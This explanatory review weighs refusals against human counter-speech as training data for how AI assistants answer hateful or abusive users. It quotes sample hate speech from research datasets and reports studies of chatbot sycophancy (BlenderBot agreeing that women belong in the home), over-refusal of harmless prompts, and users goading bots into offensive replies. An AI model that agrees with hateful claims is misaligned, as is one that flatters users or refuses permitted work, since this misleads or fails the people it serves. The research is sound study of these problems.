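# Human counter-speech as training data for how AI models answer hostile users

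## Hostile users, counter-speech and how a reply becomes training data

Counter-speech is a direct reply to hateful or harmful speech, meant to undermine that speech without being hateful itself. People write it on social media, alone or in organised groups. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also receive hateful and abusive messages, and how they reply depends heavily on the example replies their developers used in training. Those examples can be refusals, in which the assistant declines to engage with the user's message or fulfil the request, or dialogues in which a person answered someone hostile by arguing the point, calming things down or calling out the behaviour. It is an open question whether such dialogues teach a language model, the text-predicting system inside an assistant, to handle hostile users better than refusals do.

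*CROWDCOUNTER* (Saha, Datta and colleagues, 2024), a paper that presents a dataset of hateful posts and written answers to them, gives this sample of hate speech: "The vast majority of Muslims are unemployed and refuse to work." If a user typed that to an assistant, the assistant could refuse to discuss a religious group in those terms. It could also rebut the claim, as the expert who answered the sample did: "All Muslim people I know are employed and hardworking individuals." A model has no acquaintances, so it could not honestly say this and would need to cite employment figures instead. A third option is to ask calmly what the user has seen or read that led to this view. Refusing ends the discussion. A rebuttal addresses the claim but risks an argument, while a question may calm the exchange but leaves the claim unchallenged for at least one more turn.

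### Kinds of hostile user

A hostile user is someone who sends a model hateful, extremist or abusive messages, aimed either at other people or at the model. The label covers people in very different situations.

Some users express hatred of a third group, as in the message about Muslims. Saha and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred toward a person or group, or is meant to humiliate or insult them, because of attributes such as race, religion, disability or gender. Such a message usually contains a claim that someone can answer.

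Extremist advocacy goes further, because the user argues for a violent movement or for violence itself. In another *CROWDCOUNTER* sample, the writer proposes burning down mosques as a solution to "all our problems". Someone who writes this may be a committed believer or trying out an idea they came across elsewhere, and an assistant has little way of telling which from one message.

When a user abuses the assistant, no third group is involved. The user insults or threatens the model, often without making a claim that anyone could rebut, so there is little for counter-speech in the strict sense to answer. The candidate replies are de-escalation, which aims to lower the hostility of the exchange whether or not it argues the point, and boundary setting, which responds explicitly to the user's tone or treatment of the assistant.

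Some users become abusive during a harmless task. For example, someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets a wrong one three times and swears. The most useful reply is probably a correct formula. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, makes a similar distinction in its usage policy, which bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, according to *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026). The ban doesn't cover everyday frustration, criticism or legitimate testing, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026).

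### How common abuse is

The figure the press repeats most often comes from a November 2026 study by Searchable, an analytics company. Searchable analysed 8 million messages that people sent to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT between September 2025 and September 2026, according to *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news story from 24 Канал. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes results showing that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one of these assistants in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

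Most of this hostility looks like the spreadsheet case. According to *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same study, 52% of hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding, and 8% followed a refusal or a lecture.

The share of users who say they have ever sworn at a chatbot depends a good deal on how they are asked. In a survey described in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% said they had. Counting derogatory words has a different weakness, because the count also includes swearing in fiction, in pasted text and about other people.

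The most careful count comes from an academic paper, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), which examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, containing about 1.5 million user messages. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from a public demo and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try out and compare models. The researchers searched for word patterns that signal hostility or pressure directed at the assistant, including insults, threats and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). They also used labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, a model that marks toxic content whoever its target is.

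At least one detector fired on 4.96% of user messages, but many of these were false alarms or had nothing to do with the assistant. Only 9 of the 78 messages that matched the profanity patterns were real abuse of the model, so counting swear words can greatly overstate abuse. Zeng and colleagues therefore took a narrower raw count, 3.00% of messages, and corrected it for the error rates they had measured, which gave 0.90%. This figure still covers more than insults, because about half of the genuine cases from the pattern list were jailbreaks, other pressure on the model, or sexual solicitation. It may also be too low, because when a person checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, 4 of them belonged in the count. Visitors to an arena come partly to provoke the models, so the rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

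A third of users can insult an assistant at least once even if fewer than 1% of messages contain insults. For example, someone who sends 400 messages a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an insult, has about a 33% chance of insulting the assistant at least once that year. This calculation assumes that messages are independent, which isn't true of real users, so it is only an illustration.

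For training data, the disagreement between the two detectors may matter more than the rate. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that the classifier had marked as harassment or hate but the pattern list had missed. Only 18 (8.1%) targeted the assistant. The rest were mostly requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes and stories. So a good deal of the group hatred that reaches a chatbot comes as requests for hateful text, whereas counter-speech on social media answers people who have asserted something. A model trained on answers to assertions would have to apply what it learned to requests. Neither the study's nor Searchable's reported results include a category for extremist advocacy, so its share is unknown.

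Premeditated hostility and frustration tended to appear at different points in a conversation. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common in the first message, at 1.14% before any correction for false alarms, and fell by half in the next. Flags for profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% by the twelfth. With factors such as conversation length held constant, the odds of a hostile message were roughly twice as high after a refusal as after other replies. After an apology, they were about one and a half times as high. Zeng and colleagues rightly make no causal claim, since a person who asks for forbidden things is more likely both to be refused and to swear at the assistant. Still, developers who expect a refusal to end trouble should know that more trouble tended to follow refusals in this traffic.

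### What counts as counter-speech

*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) reviews 100 papers from computer science and the social sciences and finds several overlapping terms for content that challenges hateful discourse in non-aggressive language. "Counter-narrative" is the easiest to confuse with counter-speech. Some researchers reserve it for deliberate strategic communication in a political, policy or military setting, and it often appears in work on preventing violent extremism. A counter-narrative challenges a whole worldview, for example by offering a different account of events or by showing people who defy a stereotype, and it doesn't have to answer anyone. The Redirect Method, for example, shows alternative videos to people whose searches suggest an interest in extremist groups. This may be good prevention, but it doesn't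 give a model a message and reply to learn from, as counter-speech does by answering something a particular person wrote.

Chung and colleagues describe any piece of counter-speech by its speaker, strategy, recipient and purpose. The recipient can be the author of the hate, its target or a bystander. In a private chat with an assistant, the user is usually the only reader, so a reply written to encourage the targets of abuse, or to show bystanders that somebody objects, loses most of its purpose.

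For strategy, Saha and colleagues use six types. The pairs below are ones they print as samples, with the hateful messages summarised.

| Type | Message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Muslims are too different and should be sent away | "I have met so many Muslim people adhering to British values." |
| Humour | China was right to make Muslims eat pork | Being made to eat peas as a child only made the writer hate peas more |
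| Questioning | Jews organise minorities to vote against white people | "Where is the evidence for this claim?" |
| Warning | The world would be better without Muslims | "Online communication is permanent, so please choose your words carefully." |
| Shaming | Burning down mosques would solve everything | "That sounds a lot like terrorism to me." |
| Contradiction | Islam does nothing for science | "Apart from all the scientists that are also Muslim?" |

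The list derives from eight strategies that Benesch and colleagues identified on Twitter in 2016, which included presenting facts. Saha and colleagues left facts out as a type because factual replies may not be very effective, though their writers could add facts to any reply. They also told the writers to avoid insults, slurs and threats of offline punishment. Other researchers have been less strict. Chung and colleagues note that two studies of Twitter and YouTube counted hostile language as a type of counter-speech. Training data collected under the label "counter-speech" can therefore include abuse.

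### From reply to training example

Developers usually build an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This text can include arguments from public forums, so the model may be trained on plenty of counter-speech and hate before developers start shaping how it replies. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of example replies, each attached to the conversation that led up to it. In preference training, people or other models judge which of two replies is better, and training makes replies like the better one more probable. Counter-speech can be part of the raw text in pretraining, a reply to imitate in fine-tuning, or the reply judged better than a refusal in preference training.

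Fine-tuning is where the choice of replies is easiest to see at work. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(next token | conversation so far)

The sum includes only the tokens of the example reply. The user's message is part of the conversation so far, so it affects the probabilities, but the model isn't trained to predict the hateful words in it.

For the message about unemployed Muslims, the example reply might be "Where is the evidence", with each word counted as one token. If the model at first gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, each calculated given the words before it, the loss with natural logarithms is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 4.82. After some training the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the loss falls to about 1.41. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the reply that the developers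 chose, not whether that reply is wise or kind.

The formula alone suggests why that choice could matter. If four hateful messages make different claims but are all paired with the same refusal, a model that gives the whole refusal a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on each, even if it ignores the claims. If the data also contains harmless messages with ordinary answers, the model only has to learn when to refuse. With refusal-only data, which contains only harmful or hateful messages paired with refusals, it doesn't have to learn even that, because a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless messages because they resemble harmful ones, would not increase the loss.

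If each of the four messages now has its own rebuttal, a model that detects hate but doesn't distinguish between claims can do no better than give each reply a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 per message. With a thousand claims and rebuttals, the loss would be 6.91. To lower its loss further, the model has to use the content of the message to pick the reply that fits.

This argument is based on what the loss rewards, and a real model could behave differently. A pretrained model can already use the content of a message, and fine-tuning on a single refusal does not necessarily destroy that ability. Some counter-speech also fails to address the specific claim it answers. "Where is the evidence for this claim?" would fit nearly any hateful assertion, and the warning about online communication would fit all of them. In the dataset that Saha and colleagues collected, the most distinctive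 words in the warnings were "online", "banned", "permanent", "choose" and "remember", and in the questions "comment", "wonder", "make", "facts" and "vague". Nine of those ten words occur in the sample replies that the writers saw beforehand, which suggests that many writers reworked a template. A model can learn a stock rebuttal as easily as a stock refusal, so the argument favours human replies only to the extent that they are specific to the message they answer.

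There are three broad views on how to train an assistant to handle hostile users. The first is that it should decline to engage with hateful or abusive messages and leave the conversation if the abuse continues. The second is that developers should train models on dialogues in which people rebutted, calmed or called out hostility, because those dialogues show how to stay in a difficult exchange and answer it. The third is that developers should write down the principles an assistant should follow and have models generate and judge the replies, with little or no need for human counter-speech.

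## The case for refusing or ending the conversation

To rebut the claim that most Muslims are unemployed, an assistant has to find employment figures for the right country and year and quote them correctly. If it invents a figure, it misinforms the user and gives them a fair reason to distrust the rest of the reply. A refusal such as "I won't discuss Muslims in those terms" makes no claim about employment, so it can't be wrong about it. Refusals are also short and much the same every time, so developers can read them in advance, which they can't do with a rebuttal the model composes on the spot.

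Someone who wants to trick an assistant into saying something vile needs it to keep talking, so a refusal gives them little to exploit. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, hired people online to goad early chatbots into offensive replies over conversations of 14 turns. The odds of an unacceptable reply rose by about 15% with each turn, or about fourfold over ten turns, after controlling for the choice of chatbot and the person's experience with the task. The researchers suspected that people were working out that bot's weak points. They didn't expect the same rise in ordinary conversation, so the finding supports leaving early only when the user is out to provoke.

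Many users also never asked for a debate. A person who makes a crude generalisation while asking for help with a letter may want only the letter. A company whose assistant corrects such people has to decide which opinions deserve correction. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) note in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* that an organisation may not want its system to express any opinion. This objection applies more to arguing with users than to calming them down. It also applies to long refusals, since a paragraph explaining why a remark was offensive still lectures the user.

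A sensible version of this view, like Anthropic's usage policy, makes an exception for everyday frustration.

### Canned replies in early chatbots

Chatbot developers were using deflection before today's assistants existed. The Facebook researchers behind the goading experiment had described their methods a year earlier in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). They worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions and then on friendlier conversations. Without safety measures, it tended to agree with people. When someone wrote that women belong in the home, it answered, "They sure do."

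Xu and colleagues added a classifier that checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either one, the bot sent a canned reply. Removing offensive text from the training data would not have solved the problem because, as they point out, a model trained without it has no examples of how to answer hostility and may copy the user's language or simply agree.

The researchers considered two kinds of canned reply. One apologized, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", and thanked the user for talking. The other changed the subject to one picked at random from 1,087 safe topics. For example, the bot answered the remark about women by offering to talk about Piccadilly Circus. The researchers chose to change the subject because people found it more engaging. When judges compared each version with the original bot and said which they would rather talk to at length, 40% chose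 the version that apologized and 46% chose the version that changed the subject. Only the 40% result was significantly worse than an even split.

The filter worked well by the researchers' measure. On 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, it raised the share of acceptable replies from 55% to 94.4%, and it interrupted only 0.3% of replies in ordinary chat. Adding a second classifier, for sensitive topics such as politics and religion, raised the share of acceptable replies to 96.6% but increased interruptions in ordinary chat to 4.8%.

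Xu and colleagues also trained the model itself to deflect. They replaced the human reply with a change of subject in every training example the classifier flagged, and kept normal conversation in the training data. This version gave acceptable replies 78.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% when they used the same classifier as a filter.

These scores measure whether the bot said something offensive, so an invitation to discuss Piccadilly Circus passes even though it does nothing about the user's remark. The filter could also deflect people who were doing counter-speech. In a sample conversation from *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), a paper on how chatbots take criticism, someone objects that it is sexist to say women belong in the kitchen, and the filtered bot proposes talking about backstroke. The unfiltered bot does worse, insisting that the remark is biology and not sexism. Xu and colleagues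 called for research on replies other than deflection that models could match to the offence.

### Deflection with real users

*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) tested several replies to members of the public who made offensive remarks to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. It covered 13,276 of these conversations, collected between May and August 2020, and counted how often the user said something offensive again.

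| Strategy | Example | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the topic | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Avoid it and change the subject | The same, then "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 47% |
| Point out the offence and change the subject | "That is a very suggestive thing to say." | 47% |
| Empathise and change the subject | "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't." | 43% |
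| Ask why | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |

Most of the effect came from changing the topic. After a bare refusal, nearly everyone offended again, usually in the next turn. This counts against the idea that refusing discourages provocateurs by denying them a reaction, and it fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that hostility was more likely after refusals. It counts less against ending the conversation, since the user then has no next turn in which to offend.

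The test gives only weak support to the worry about lecturing. When the bot also changed the subject, adding a sentence to tell users that their remark was inappropriate made no significant difference, for better or worse. Asking users why they made the remark, which resembles the questioning type of counter-speech, did worst. However, more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and "Why did you say that?" invites a person to repeat a sexual remark. "Where is the evidence?" might not invite someone to repeat a claim about Muslims in the same way.

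Two other studies also favour some form of avoidance. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a report on another chatbot test, found that users repeated the offence less often when the bot avoided the topic, used their name and offered a new subject than when it responded with empathy or confrontation. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser found that crowdworkers consistently rated "polite refusal" highly. Together with the Alexa results, this suggests that the reply onlookers find most fitting may do little to stop the abuse.

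### Offering alternatives without a firm refusal

Newer models can refuse and then offer something useful, such as an explanation or a safer alternative. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such replies by steering, which means adding chosen directions (lists of numbers) to a model's internal activations while it writes. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmful prompts it obeyed from its average on harmful prompts it refused. For an alternative direction, they subtracted the average for curt refusals from the average for refusals that included an explanation and a safe alternative, then removed any overlap with the refusal direction.

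When the model writes token *i* of a maximum *T*, its activation *h* becomes:

h′ = h + a(1 − √(i/T)) · v_refusal + b(1 + √(i/T)) · v_alternative

For Meta's Llama 3.1, the researchers set *a* to 1.5 and *b* to 1.0. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the refusal strength has fallen from 1.5 to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen from 1.0 to 1.5. The reply should therefore open with a firm refusal and become more constructive as it goes on.

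The researchers also tested each direction alone. With only the refusal direction, 24.4% of replies to harmful requests offered an alternative, and 5.5% of those alternatives contained unsafe content. With only the alternative direction, 66.6% offered one, and 24.9% of those were unsafe. With both, the figures were 74.6% and 18.0%. Unsafe alternatives therefore made up about 1% of all replies with the refusal direction, 17% with the alternative direction and 13% with both, so adding the opening refusal reduced unsafe replies but left most of them.

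That supports the cautious side, but another model, Qwen2.5, offered alternatives in 89.8% of its replies without steering, and only 6.1% of those were unsafe. A model can evidently learn to be constructive while producing much less unsafe content than the steered Llama did.

All of this concerns harmful requests, where the danger is that the model provides something it should withhold. A user who only insults the model isn't requesting anything, so a constructive reply doesn't carry that risk. Among hostile users, those who request hateful text come closest to this case. An assistant that looks for a friendly alternative to a racist joke could end up writing a milder racist joke.

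### How refusal training spreads to harmless messages

The main objection to this view is that a model trained to refuse hateful messages may also refuse harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A harmful prompt is mostly made of harmless parts. Their example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate those phrases with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

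To test this, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless content was left. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refuses very little, to minimise a weighted loss:

L = α · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

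Setting α to 1 gives refusal-only data. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts, and after refusal-only training it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, which gives most of the weight to answers to harmless prompts, it still refused 71%. It refused looser paraphrases less often, down to 45% for the loosest. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless questions that the model refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did. Both results fit the idea that a model that learns to refuse some prompts will also refuse prompts that resemble them.

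If a model refuses harmless messages because they contain harmless phrases that appeared only beside refusals in its training data, developers should train it on those phrases beside helpful answers. Xue and colleagues made 248 such examples from the trigger phrases and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. The table shows the share of harmless messages that the Llama 3 model refused.

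| Harmless messages | Before training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General questions | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Prompts designed to provoke over-refusal | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

Training with the matched examples left the model slightly less guarded than training with Alpaca. On one set of harmful requests, the share that got past its refusals fell from 85.7% before training to 8.0% with the matched examples and 1.4% with Alpaca. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they could have missed refusals that were worded differently.

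A few hundred well-chosen examples nearly eliminated absurd refusals, such as refusing to do arithmetic. They helped much less with harmless messages that closely resemble harmful ones, which matter most here. Xue and colleagues didn't test hateful messages, but if the same mechanism applies, a model trained to refuse the claim about unemployed Muslims could also refuse a plain question about Muslim employment rates. Many of the people asking that question would be Muslims, researchers or teachers.

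Counter-speech data may have the same problem. If every training message that mentions Muslims is followed by a rebuttal, the model could learn to rebut innocent questions about them. Developers would need matched harmless examples whether they train on refusals or counter-speech.

### Whether silence reads as consent

The second objection is that a user may take a neutral reply as agreement. Dinan and colleagues call it the "yea-sayer effect" when a system agrees with a harmful remark or answers it in some other unsatisfactory way. They point out that a reply such as "I agree with you!" can be harmless by itself but harmful after a hateful statement, so they don't accept a low rate of repeat offences as proof that a reply is adequate. Li and colleagues had the same worry about their own results. Alexa's default voice was female and most of the abuse was sexual, so a bot that cheerfully changed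 the subject to music might leave users thinking that such remarks would go unnoticed elsewhere.

Defenders of refusal can reply that ending an exchange also signals disapproval. If someone makes a racist remark at a party and the listener says "I'm not talking to you about this" and walks off, nobody takes that for agreement. This argument is strong when the assistant gives its reason for refusing or ending the conversation, and weak when it just changes the subject. But a user can learn from even a clear ending that the remark was unacceptable without learning that it was false. Someone who already believes that institutions hide the truth about a minority may take the ending as confirmation. Abuse of the assistant usually contains no claim that needs rebutting, so the case for ending the conversation is stronger there than it is for hatred of other groups.

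### Evidence that would change their minds

The worry about false rebuttals depends on how often models get facts wrong. If fact-checkers reviewed thousands of rebuttals, including ones written after the user had pushed back several times, and found few errors, that worry would be much weaker.

A live test like the one on Alexa, but with hateful claims instead of sexual remarks, would bear on the rest. It would need to randomly assign users to a rebuttal, a refusal with a change of topic, or an end to the conversation. It would also need to track users' later conversations, because ending a conversation rules out a second offence within it and would automatically look like the best response. If the users who got rebuttals came back less hostile, and the model was no easier to goad into unsafe replies, refusal would be hard to defend as the default. Persistent over-refusal would be a weaker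 reason to abandon that default, because it counts against training a model to refuse at the first hateful message but much less against letting it end the conversation after the tenth insult.

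## The case for training on people's counter-speech

Without its filter, BlenderBot agreed with a user who said that women belong in the home. Supporters of training on counter-speech say this happens because chat models learn to reply from conversations in which people mostly get along. People discuss hobbies, comfort each other or help with a task, and hardly anyone has to answer a remark like that one. A model trained on such data has few examples of someone disagreeing well, so it agrees or says something neutral. Training it to refuse gives it a way out of the conversation without teaching it how to stay and object.

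On this view, developers should train the model on people's replies to hostile speech. Someone who answers an insult about unemployed Muslims has to find the claim in it, guess whether the speaker is angry or repeating something they heard, and pick a tone that keeps the other person talking. These judgments would be hard to write down as a rule, but a good reply reflects them even if its writer couldn't explain them.

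### Where models learn to agree

The first half of this argument has held up fairly well. Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this explanation by testing three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model with no tendency to agree would side with the user about half the time.

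| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The models already leaned towards agreement after pretraining. Most of the later increase in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 came before preference training, but OLMo 3's largest increase came in a final stage of reinforcement learning. Across this test and two others, every fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training.

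Part of another test measured how often a model accepts the assumption behind a statement instead of challenging it, which is closer to the case of hateful claims. Most of the models did this often after pretraining, and the rate changed little afterwards. But fine-tuning can also reduce agreement. When users pushed back against correct answers to maths and medical questions, all three models gave way less often after fine-tuning than after pretraining.

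Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data that most strongly activated each model's internal direction for agreeing with users. The top four datasets for every model were fine-tuning datasets, and the highest-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". A collection of human preference data scored lower than the models' own fine-tuning and preference data. That is mildly encouraging for people who want to train on human replies, but the datasets also differ in topic. Much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had been through preference training themselves, so human preferences may still have contributed indirectly.

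None of these tests used hateful messages, and current models have a different fault when they answer harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how language models word their refusals, finds that they often judge the request unacceptable and tell the user how to behave, but rarely apologize or show empathy. More helpfully, 55% of the replies offered an alternative or changed the topic. BlenderBot needed to learn to object at all, while a current model that already objects could still learn from people how to do it without lecturing.

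### ProsocialDialog

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) was the founding attempt to supply such examples. "Prosocial" means following social norms and benefiting other people or society. The researchers needed conversations in which one speaker repeatedly says objectionable things and the other answers well each time. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote the objectionable lines, and crowdworkers wrote the replies.

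The first line of each conversation was based on an existing text. Some of these texts came from collections of everyday moral situations, many of them taken from Reddit, and others from a collection of social media posts that express bias against groups. The crowdworkers then based their replies on rules of thumb, which are one-sentence social norms such as "You should look out for others."

Kim and colleagues gave the crowdworkers three tactics:

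- Ask first. A question about what the speaker means or why they think so comes before any judgement.
- Show empathy, either for the speaker or for the people the speaker would hurt.
- Show how to change, by suggesting something better the speaker could do.

One sample from the dataset comes from late in such a conversation. The speaker, whose lines GPT-3 writes, has been planning to threaten a classmate and has ignored earlier advice. He says, "I just want to make someone else's life miserable." The crowdworker replies that he needs to stop, that the classmate may have a medical problem, and that he should try to help. The reply draws on two rules of thumb, the one about looking out for others and "It's wrong to threaten someone." The crowdworker no longer asks questions and shows empathy only for the classmate, but still offers the speaker an alternative to the threat, which a refusal would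 not have done.

The finished dataset has 58,137 dialogues with 331,362 utterances, or 5.7 per dialogue, and 160,295 rules of thumb. Crowdworkers also labelled the seriousness of each of the problematic speaker's turns as "casual", "needs caution" or "needs intervention", and gave a written reason for each label. There are 497,043 of these reasons, exactly three for every second utterance. In the sample, one worker chose caution and two chose intervention, and the final label was intervention. The final label could also record disagreement about caution, with grades such as "possibly needs caution".

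One reason for grading messages like this, given in *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023), is that a system that simply marks certain sensitive messages as "unsafe" or "toxic" can shut out the minority users who send them. The survey also compares ProsocialDialog with the Moral Integrity Corpus, which attaches rules of thumb to 38,000 pairs of questions and AI answers. ProsocialDialog's conversations continue after the first reply, unlike those in the corpus, so a model can learn what to say to someone who has heard the objection and doesn't care.

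The dataset has two gaps as training data for answering hostile users. Much of it isn't counter-speech in the strict sense, because it responds to people who plan to do things like cheat in an exam or bully a classmate, which is wrong but doesn't express hatred of a group. None of the seeds came from people abusing a chatbot, so the replies show little about how an assistant should respond to insults aimed at it.

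ProsocialDialog also can't show which replies calm a real person, because GPT-3 wrote the speaker's reactions. If the speaker backs down after a kind remark or becomes more stubborn after a firm one, that reflects how GPT-3 writes dialogue. The human-written replies are evidence only of what crowdworkers think a good reply looks like.

### Canary and Prost

Kim and colleagues trained two models on the dataset. Canary reads the conversation so far and predicts how serious it is and which rules of thumb apply. Prost writes the reply, using the conversation and the rules. In probability terms, they learn:

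Canary: p(safety label, rules | conversation)

Prost: p(reply | conversation, rules)

Given the threat to the classmate, Canary should produce "needs intervention" and something like "It's wrong to threaten someone." Prost should then turn that into a reply a person might accept. As Deng and colleagues point out, a rule of thumb may explain what is wrong with a message and still be a poor reply to the person who sent it.

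The main advantage of this split is that a developer can read the rule behind a reply. If Prost tells a user off for something harmless, the developer may see from Canary's output that Canary picked the wrong rule. Developers can also give Canary's rules to existing language models, which Kim and colleagues found made those models' replies more prosocial.

Kim and colleagues report that Prost generated more socially acceptable dialogues than other leading language and dialogue models of the time, both on conversations from ProsocialDialog and on conversations from outside it. The ProsocialDialog comparison favored Prost because, unlike the other models, it had trained on thousands of other dialogues from that dataset, with the same kind of speaker and replies written to the same guidelines. The result shows that a model can learn the crowdworkers' manner, but not that this manner suits people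 outside the dataset. The models Prost was compared with are also far less capable than those of 2026.

Prost's win on conversations it hadn't trained on is better evidence, because what it learned evidently carried over to new material. But a reply can be socially acceptable even if it is inaccurate or doesn't tell the user that a claim is wrong, so the win is only indirect evidence of how well Prost would answer a hateful message.

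### Keeping moral advice out of casual conversation

Kim and colleagues warn that training on their data alone would produce a negative chatbot. In nearly every dialogue, one speaker behaves badly and the other corrects them. A model trained only on these dialogues could learn to correct harmless users too, much as a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse harmless requests. If someone said they were skipping the gym tonight, it might remind them of the importance of looking after others.

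Researchers who later studied models trained on deliberately hazardous conversations found that the models still missed subtle unsafe situations that came up naturally and replied inappropriately in casual ones. To address this, they used a two-step fine-tuning process with what they called a socially aware contrastive loss, alongside training on prosocial dialogue.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a good reply but never tells the model which other replies would have been bad. A contrastive loss does. In its usual "n-pair" form, the model gives a score *s* to one suitable reply and to several unsuitable ones for the same conversation, and the loss is:

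L = log(1 + Σ exp(s_unsuitable − s_suitable))

For the remark about women belonging in the home, the suitable reply might be a polite objection, and the two unsuitable replies might be "They sure do" and a change of subject. An agreeable model might score these replies 0, 2 and 1 respectively, which gives a loss of log(1 + e² + e¹), or about 2.41. If training brings the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the loss falls to log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 0.41. For the remark about the gym, the unsuitable replies could include a moral objection, so the same method can discourage lecturing as well as agreement.

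This method fits counter-speech better than plain imitation does, because whether a reply is good depends so much on what was said before it. It also makes better use of people's judgement, but somebody still has to supply the bad replies and decide that they are bad.

### What later developers took from the dataset

ProsocialDialog's maintainers now recommend using COSMO instead of Prost. COSMO is a later conversation model also trained on ProsocialDialog, and they describe it as "significantly better" and easier to control.

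More recent work has mostly used ProsocialDialog to detect bad messages. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, used it to build and test guardrails, which are checks that run alongside an assistant to prevent harmful output. Their system starts from labelled examples and revises its own rules through repeated simulation. On unseen examples, it reached an F1 score of 91%, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real problems caught. It scored 25 points higher than LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, and 43 points higher than keyword search. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) also lists ProsocialDialog among the safety datasets for a dialogue-evaluation competition.

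These projects use the crowdworkers' labels, while the replies, which were the point of the original exercise, go unused or serve as background. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) does aim for better replies, for users who are in distress or facing high stakes. It leaves the underlying model unchanged and guides it as it writes, first by ruling out harmful continuations and then by favouring prosocial ones. Its data, though, were generated examples of harmful prompts and candidate replies that had passed automated safety checks and reward models, which score replies. Its developers evidently didn't think they needed thousands of people to write the replies.

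### Difficult users with model-written replies

If agreeable conversations are the problem, training on conversations with difficult users should help, even when nobody in them says anything hateful. Cheung and Yang (2026) tested almost exactly this idea in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. People who score low on agreeableness, a personality trait in psychology, tend to be sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on one of several sets of 1,431 conversations, then gave each model 300 harmful requests. The table shows how often models trained on two of those sets failed to refuse.

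| Training conversations | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | SmolLM3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| Empathetic, ordinary speakers | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Disagreeable users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

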